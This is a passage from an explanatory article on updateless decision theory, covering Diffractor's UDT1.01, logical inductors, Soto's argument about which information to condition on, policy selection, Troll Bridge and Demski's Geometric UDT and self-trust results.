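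To do this, the agent needs to know only the other branches' total contribution to its expected utility, not every detail of what happens in them. Diffractor lets past selves be vague in a similar way. A past self might believe that a habit of keeping secrets is beneficial overall, without knowing in which situations it helps. In the ten-step game, each belief state then needs a few thousand numbers, compared with about a million when the agent tracks the effect of every decision point on every other. The number still grows exponentially with the length of the game. Grouping similar situations together could reduce it further, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to group them.

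### What Diffractor proved, and on what assumptions

The result about UDT1.01 concerns *metapolicies*, which assign to each history a mixture of algorithms, one of which the agent will run on its unplanned observations. According to Diffractor, for any metapolicy, history and rival algorithm, adding a little UDT1.01 to the mixture at that history is at least as good as adding the same amount of the rival. Since this is true of every mixture, the agent should keep adding more UDT1.01. Diffractor compares this to a meal that salt always improves more than any other ingredient, so that the best possible meal is a block of salt.

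The comparison covers small changes at one history at a time, so it doesn't rule out the traps described earlier, where an agent would gain only by changing its behaviour at several points together.

It also depends on assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong", and the published posts don't set them all out. One that they do discuss is part of the argument for thinking before acting. An agent that waits can choose whichever act its later self rates highest, which by that self's estimates is at least as good as any act it could fix on now. Waiting therefore looks at least as good as deciding now, provided that choosing an act now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to think the act is worth. This assumption fails if the later self's estimates are predictably wrong, or if an opponent responds only to early promises. The correction term is meant to handle such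 cases, but it relies on the past self having judged them well.

### Questions for an earlier self

To run UDT1.01, an agent needs a source of beliefs about its own calculations. The natural candidate is a *logical inductor*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues define it using an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the inductor's probability for that statement. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, a share in "this digit is a 7" should cost about 10 cents. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

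Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this condition. Its probabilities become consistent in the limit, and it often recognizes patterns long before it could prove them. But it is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't make decisions. Its early beliefs can also be almost anything, which is a serious problem for an agent that defers to them.

Diffractor couldn't plug a logical inductor directly into UDT1.01. The fifth part of *UDT1.01* explains that an agent may later ask its past self about any of an enormous number of situations. In a game of a hundred steps, with two possible acts and two possible observations at each step, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions of the form "what does taking this act in that situation do for my expected utility?" The past self can't have listed all the answers in advance, so it must work out each one when asked. A standard inductor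 can't answer one question at a time, because its traders may base any bet on any other price, which means it has to settle all its prices together. It would also have to check that no trader had overspent across all the possible questions.

Diffractor's partial solution sorts statements by length into infinitely many levels. Traders start at the lowest level and carry their money up. At each level, they may look only at prices from that level or below, on the same day or earlier. The inductor can then price any statement by solving a finite number of smaller problems, and it can check traders' budgets level by level.

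Letting a past self compute its answers raises the question of how long it may think. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because the trillionth digit of π is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $1,000 to an agent willing to pay the $100 when it is even. A past self with time to calculate the digit would learn that it is even and refuse the deal. Diffractor would let the past self think for a time proportional to the length of the question. "The trillionth digit" is a short phrase, so the past self doesn't have time to calculate the digit, and the agent pays. If the bet were about whether 206,892,346 is even, the past self would know the answer as soon as it had read the number, and the agent would refuse.

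The hotel leaves several problems unsolved. Diffractor's argument for the optimality of UDT1.01 uses a Dutch book in which traders bet on present expected utility after looking at the prices of longer statements about the future, but the rule against looking at higher floors forbids this. Traders can also push a price to an extreme with very small bets, so they could make the agent think that its present acts had a large influence on its past and lock it into foolish commitments. Diffractor suggests auctions, in which a trader would have to commit a significant sum to claim that a situation matters, but hasn't worked out how to run them.

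Finally, no trader can keep prices sensible on very high floors every day, because money tied up in distant bets takes too long to come back. Early beliefs about sufficiently remote questions will therefore be worthless. Diffractor would like later selves to ignore those beliefs, but they will do so only if the early selves also believe that such remote acts barely affect them.

### Where the work stands

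Diffractor planned ten posts and promised in the introduction that the eighth would contain the algorithm. The index of *UDT1.01*, which dates from March 2024, lists only five, so readers have a description of how UDT1.01 works but not the full algorithm.

Diffractor has since worked on learning theory directly, as first author of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). The paper is about agents whose models describe the world only partly. For example, a household robot might have exact probabilities for how objects move but only a range of possibilities for what people will do. Each model guarantees some level of reward to an agent that knows the model and chooses well. The robot's regret is how far its total reward falls below that level in the worst case the model allows. Appel and Kosoy identify a quantity that determines which classes of models an agent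 can learn, meaning that the agent's regret grows more slowly than time raised to some power less than one. In one important case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth.

This makes the learning-theory half of Diffractor's programme much more precise. A "decision" in the framework can be a whole policy for one episode, and a model can assign outcomes to policies in any way, so the framework can represent a new game with Omega in each episode. But the agent would learn from many repetitions, and Appel and Kosoy don't try to make their algorithms computationally efficient. They also don't address the unsolved problems with UDT1.01.

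Demski and colleagues take a different approach to unplanned observations. They treat the agent's entire belief state as its observation, so a policy maps belief states to acts. This runs into the size problem again, because a statement that lists all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any statement it has yet assigned a probability to. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for such long statements. Under these rules, the inductor's changes in probability can be interpreted as ordinary Bayesian updates, which an updateless agent can plan over.

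The agent would also need sensible beliefs about the consequences of its acts in each of these belief states. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions on its beliefs. For example, if the agent is confident of a general claim, it should be about as confident of each instance, however long the instance takes to write down. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that conditions like these would let an agent with limited computing power use Dai's first algorithm, which chooses one act at a time.

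## Is there a rule for which information to condition on?

An agent that can't plan for everything it learns still has to decide which discoveries to let affect its actions. The obvious proposal is to learn as much as possible and then decide what to use, since an agent doesn't have to act on what it knows.

Soto argues that this only moves the problem, because the agent needs a procedure for deciding which information to use. If that procedure depends on all the information, so do the agent's acts, and the agent loses the benefit of not updating. If the procedure doesn't depend on the information, the agent is updateless and, according to Soto, isn't using the information at all.

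### Does the regress argument work?

The last step does not follow, because a policy chosen without using the information can still depend on it. For example, an updateless doctor chooses the policy "treat if positive" without seeing any test results, then uses every result to decide whether to treat.

Suppose an agent expects one of two visitors, each equally likely. One is the bookmaker, who offers a $10 bet at equal odds on whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even. The other is an Omega that runs the mugging on the same digit and asks for $100 if the digit is even. The agent has time to calculate the digit before the visitor arrives.

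| Policy | If the bookmaker comes | If Omega comes | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the digit | $0 | +$450 | +$225 |
| Use the digit with both visitors | +$10 | $0 | +$5 |
| Use it only with the bookmaker | +$10 | +$450 | +$230 |

An agent that can compute its best policy picks the last one before it calculates the digit. The digit determines the bet but plays no part in the choice of policy, so the regress argument fails for this agent. Soto accepts a similar point, that an agent that knew exactly where a fact would be useful could commit to using it only there.

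The argument has more force against an agent that can't compute its best policy. When an unfamiliar visitor arrives, this agent has to work out whether the visitor is more like the bookmaker or more like Omega, and the answer is itself new information. Similarly, a driver in a game of Chicken who is deciding whether to respond to the other driver's plans has to think about how the other would react, and may discover that the other will never swerve. The other driver can exploit this if the discovery affects the first driver's choice, but a driver who decides before thinking relies on whatever they already happened to believe. Such an agent can still act, but at some point it has to use a rule it hasn't fully checked.

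### Letting the prior decide

The simplest candidate is to ask whether the prior favours letting acts depend on each piece of information. In an example from Demski and colleagues, this test gives opposite answers for the same evidence. Omega runs the mugging with a biased coin, and the agent considers every bias equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the agent watches, say, ten practice tosses. With the usual $100 and $1,000, paying is a good bet if the probability of Heads is below 10/11.

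In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after the practice tosses the agent actually saw. The agent can then choose its response to each record of tosses separately, so under the best policy, whether it pays depends on the evidence. It pays after nine Heads in ten tosses, when the probability of Heads on the next toss is 10/12, and refuses after ten Heads, when the probability is 11/12.

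In the other version, Omega considers every record the agent might have seen and gives the prize with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would have paid. Refusing after ten Heads would reduce the chance of a prize after every other record too. The best policy is to pay no matter how the practice tosses land.

So the agent should follow the evidence if and only if Omega's prediction follows it too. A fixed list of facts to use and facts to ignore wouldn't work, because the agent should use the ten tosses in one version and ignore them in the other.

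This rule is just updateless choice, so it goes wrong when the prior is bad, as it did for the agent that gave up $998 in world A.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) let the agent correct one kind of bad prior. When the agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered, it asks what prior probability it should have given that possibility. It then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior, but it still doesn't conditionalize on what it has seen.

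In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves and he doesn't, and nothing if only he swerves. She plans never to swerve, expecting him to foresee this and give way. But he keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If p is the prior probability she should have given to meeting a crazy driver, never swerving is worth −10p, while a policy of swerving when he keeps coming is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10.

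Under the rule, Alice avoids a crash when p = 20%, but she drives on when p = 5%. A normal driver would have foreseen this and swerved, so the driver still in front of her must be crazy, and she is certain to crash.

The rule also has a drawback at 20%. A normal driver who knows how Alice will react can keep coming just to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and loses 1, but she would have lost nothing if she had never revised her prior. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and do what is best according to its revised prior. They prefer the version of the rule that is sometimes exploitable.

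### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A commenter suggested to Soto that an agent should update on its own calculations but not on its observations. This agent pays Omega when a coin toss decides the game, and it uses the trillionth digit to beat the bookmaker. It also never has a reason to avoid thinking, which should make commitment races less dangerous.

But it refuses Omega when the game depends on a digit it has calculated. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a starker case. An agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but a predictor doesn't, even though it is far more powerful in other respects. The agent can take 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that it would take 5 if the bit were 0. If the reward is 100, taking 5 on a 0 and 10 on a 1 has an expected value of ½ × 5 + ½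 × 110 = 57.5. An agent that updates on the bit takes 10 either way and never gets the reward.

Soto objects that the line between calculations and observations is unclear, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp boundary between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world. The commenter replies that a designer can draw the line by where information comes from, counting whatever arrives through the agent's inputs as an observation and whatever the agent works out internally as a calculation.

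This gives each agent a definite line, but the line can be odd. If the agent reads in a book that the trillionth digit is even, it pays Omega, because reading is an observation, but if it calculates the digit itself, it refuses, even though it knows the same fact in both cases.

Soto worries that some agents would still try to gain an advantage by committing before they calculate, even if everyone agreed on where to draw the line. The commenter was willing to accept some losses because they doubted that games like the mugging on a digit of π are common. Soto thinks that bargaining between agents that can predict each other often has the same structure. They therefore disagree partly about how often such situations arise, and neither has evidence that would settle the question.

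The commenter who compared loyalty to a prior with avoiding traps took a similar position in a December 2025 reply to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. On this view, an agent should keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. They expect a formal version of this idea to ensure that the agent eventually takes account of what it learns, but they haven't yet proved it.

### Repairing the policy when information looks harmful

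An agent can also look for signs that it is going to mishandle a fact. If it calculates that learning something would leave it worse off on average, one of its planned responses must be a mistake, because it could always ignore what it learned. The agent can then find the mistake and commit to a better response.

An updateful agent that knows Omega's rules before the toss expects to do $450 worse if it hears the result before it answers. It traces this loss to its planned response to Heads and commits to paying.

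This doesn't help an agent that first hears of the game after the toss. The agent must also be able to estimate what a fact is worth without learning it. In Chicken this may be impossible, because the agent has to think about the other driver's plans to work out whether knowing them would hurt. Soto adds that an agent that repaired every such fault would end up completely updateless, and so depend entirely on its original prior.

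The commenter who proposed these repairs had an answer for Chicken. With the earlier payoffs (10 for winning, 0 for giving way and −20 for a crash), the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 5 to each. Suppose the other driver has instead committed to never swerving. If the agent goes straight with probability q, the other driver gets

10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q,

which is less than 5 when q is above 1/6. The other driver would then have done better to agree to the coin toss.

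Under this policy, the agent loses more than 3.3 on average whenever it meets such a driver. Soto asks why the agent should go straight once it knows that the other driver has already committed. The policy benefits the agent if other drivers anticipate it and give up on bullying. But a driver with a different idea of a fair deal might have adopted a similar policy to punish the agent's policy, and in that case the two sometimes crash.

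### Thinking briefly, then choosing a policy

An older proposal, from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2017), has the agent think in two stages. The agent first runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how the agent uses the later beliefs to pick an act. If the full calculation takes n steps, the first stage might take log n, which is about 20 steps for a million-step calculation, using base 2.

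The agent doesn't have to sort facts into those it will use and those it will ignore. Its policy could be to take whichever act looks best according to its later beliefs, which is ordinary updating, or to pay Omega whatever those beliefs imply about the digit.

Demski shows that an agent using this method eventually pays in the mugging on a digit of π, provided that the first stage is too short to calculate the digit. The method also works in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing power than the agent. Such an agent can work out exactly what the predictor did and may then take both boxes. The predictor expects this and leaves the large box empty. With policy selection, the agent decides to take one box before it can work out the prediction. A predictor that can follow the short first stage will foresee this and fill the box.

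Choosing the length of the first stage is difficult. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 steps to form sensible beliefs about Omega and a million to calculate the trillionth digit. If it chooses its policy after 100 steps, the policy may be foolish. If it chooses after two million, it already knows that the digit is even and decides to refuse. Anywhere from 1,000 steps to just under a million works. But if Omega uses a digit that takes only 50 steps to calculate, no length works, because the agent will know the digit long before it has sensible beliefs about Omega.

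A shorter first stage covers more cases like the mugging, but the agent takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off and has no principle for choosing the stage's length, so he calls policy selection "just a dirty trick".

An agent may learn some facts too early for any first stage to come before them. In one of Demski's examples, a creator reads an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers is a nuisance to the agent, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it decides to plant them. But if its designer gives it sense data or facts about itself from the start, it can infer that it exists, and then it sees no reason to plant them.

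Changing the length doesn't help with a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying where it is. Now and then it picks a policy at random, to find out what happens. If it crosses during one of these experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. It should obviously cross on purpose, but Demski sketches a proof that it eventually won't:

1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to 0. Then it never crosses on purpose.
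2. If it crosses anyway, it must be experimenting, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does lead to 0.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that *if* it has a proof that crossing leads to 0, then crossing leads to 0.
4. By Löb's theorem in logic, a system that can prove "if I can prove X, then X" can also prove X. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0, and stays where it is.

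A short first stage delays this discovery, but the stage gets longer as n increases, so the agent eventually finds the proof. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that it needed more checking.

Richard Ngo later asked whether an earlier stage could decide how to use the first stage. With a million steps in total, the earlier stage would have about 4 steps and the next about 20. Soto replied that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but leave the most important decision to cruder beliefs. Demski would prefer to start from people's intuitions about which facts an agent should disregard. An agent that disregards too much may let imaginary beings control its behaviour, while one that disregards too little may miss chances to cooperate.

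Because the first stage keeps getting longer, an agent of this kind doesn't disregard any fact forever. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* states a similar condition, which Demski calls "Eventual Learning", for agents that learn over time. At each moment, the agent ranks its policies by the beliefs it held at some earlier moment, and that earlier moment must keep moving forward without limit.

For example, an agent might always use its beliefs from ten weeks ago. If Omega comes every week with a new coin, the agent always pays, because ten weeks ago it didn't know how this week's coin would land. If Omega comes every week with the *same* coin, the agent pays ten times and then stops. This fits the intuition that paying forever would be foolish.

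Beforehand, the agent wouldn't approve of stopping, because by its original beliefs that means turning down good bets. It would gladly sign a contract that forced it to continue. Demski doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy the condition. The condition also doesn't determine whether the delay should be ten weeks or ten years.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes a general aim of allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski's most concrete proposal of this kind is *Geometric UDT*, from November 2025. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out how good the outcome would be under each one if it simply updated. This is the fallback. It then looks for the policy π that maximizes the product, over all the hypotheses h, of the gains

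E(u | π, h) − E(u | fallback, h),

where no gain may be negative. The mathematician John Nash proposed the same formula for dividing the benefits of a deal between people.

The AI in the earlier example would make rainbows whatever it found out, because the values in question were "nosy". Its fallback is to make whichever of rainbows and puppies humans turn out to value. If they value puppies, the fallback is worth 90 and making only rainbows is worth 0, so the bargaining rule excludes the rainbow policy. No policy improves on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so under the rule the AI can do no better than the fallback. By the AI's own prior, the fallback's expected value is 5 lower than the rainbow policy's.

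The counterfactual mugging is harder for this proposal, because the agent's choice depends on how the designer divides up the prior. If Heads and Tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses, because on Heads paying only loses money. It would pay if Omega also ran a second game on the same toss with the sides reversed, since paying in both games gains $900 whichever way the coin lands. But if the toss is an event *within* one hypothesis, the agent pays even without the second game, for an average gain of $450.

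Another problem is that two hypotheses with exactly opposite values can block a policy that would be an improvement under every other hypothesis, because any policy that does better under one does worse under the other. A very broad prior will contain many such pairs. Demski suggests bargaining only among a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one, but doesn't explain how to choose the coalition.

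### Commitments as programs

Soto describes the full range of possible rules more formally. Soto says that an agent "updates on" a fact if some of its acts would have been different had the fact been different. This is broader than conditionalization. Even the updateless doctor updates on test results in this sense, and an agent that updated on nothing would always act the same way.

Suppose an agent might learn three facts, p, q and r, and can commit to ignoring any set of them when choosing how to act. There are eight possible commitments, from ignoring none of the facts to ignoring all three. Ignoring p and q is stricter than ignoring p alone. But ignoring p alone is neither stricter nor looser than ignoring q alone, so the commitments don't all lie on one scale from updateful to updateless.

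With infinitely many possible facts, an agent generally can't list the ones it will ignore. It needs a program that accepts or rejects any given statement. There are more sets of statements than programs, so most sets don't correspond to a commitment any agent could make.

A program that rejects every statement containing the word "dare" is easy to predict but will make many bad decisions. A program that runs a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each statement may make better decisions, but the agent can't foresee them all. If another agent responds to what the copy works out, the harm may also occur before the copy has rejected anything.

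When the agent chooses a program, it knows only part of what each one would accept. It can study the programs further or commit to one. But the agent may be better off not knowing that a program accepts a particular statement. So when it decides how long to study the programs, it again faces the question of which information to condition on. Soto concludes that refining the formalism further wouldn't help much in choosing a commitment.

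### Is the choice really free?

Soto and Demski used logical inductors in their joint work on updateless agents, hoping to combine the benefits of learning with those of commitment. According to Soto, they instead became convinced that what to update on is a *free parameter*, which someone has to set because the theory does not.

If an agent can compute its best policy, its prior determines what it should do with every fact, so it only has to choose the prior. Every Bayesian has to make that choice, but a bad prior can do lasting harm when the agent is updateless. An agent with limited computing power also has to choose how long to think before it settles on a policy. Neither choice has much effect on which information the agent should condition on when nobody responds to its policy.

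One way to narrow the options is to require a rule that an agent wouldn't want to replace. Demski and colleagues frame this as trust between an agent's successive selves, where an earlier self trusts a later one if it wouldn't modify the later self when given the chance. They prove that an agent that uses its prior to choose its whole policy never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming that results depend only on its outward behavior.

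This weakens Demski's own 2024 defense of partial updating, which relied partly on nobody having proved such a theorem for updateless agents. The agent with the ten-week delay, by contrast, would modify itself if it could. But the theorem holds for any prior, however unreasonable, so a designer can't use self-trust to choose a prior.

The theorem also covers only agents that can work out a complete policy. For agents that choose one act at a time, Demski and colleagues need much stronger assumptions. For example, the agent must be able to judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

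Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), makes the setting more realistic. The earlier paper treated self-modification as a special kind of act that always works, while the new one gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's calculations (Demski, *understanding trust project update*, 2026). Demski has since moved away from combining updatelessness with learning. According to a 2026 profile by MATS, a research mentoring programme (*Abram Demski*), Demski now studies trust between agents that do update, with one logical inductor representing human science and philosophy and another representing progress in AI.

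A rule that does well under every reasonable prior would count against the free-parameter conclusion. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* leaves open a related question, whether there is a prior broad enough for learning under which an ordinary updateless agent eventually takes account of every fact and still learns to pay in muggings with new coins. A proof that agents with different priors would end up making the same commitments, much as the beliefs of conditionalizers often converge, would also count against the conclusion. So would an objective account of which calculations depend on which others, though Soto doubts that there is one.

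A rule that works well only with the agents we are likely to meet would be useful, but it wouldn't refute Soto and Demski, because its designer would have set the parameter by learning about those agents first.
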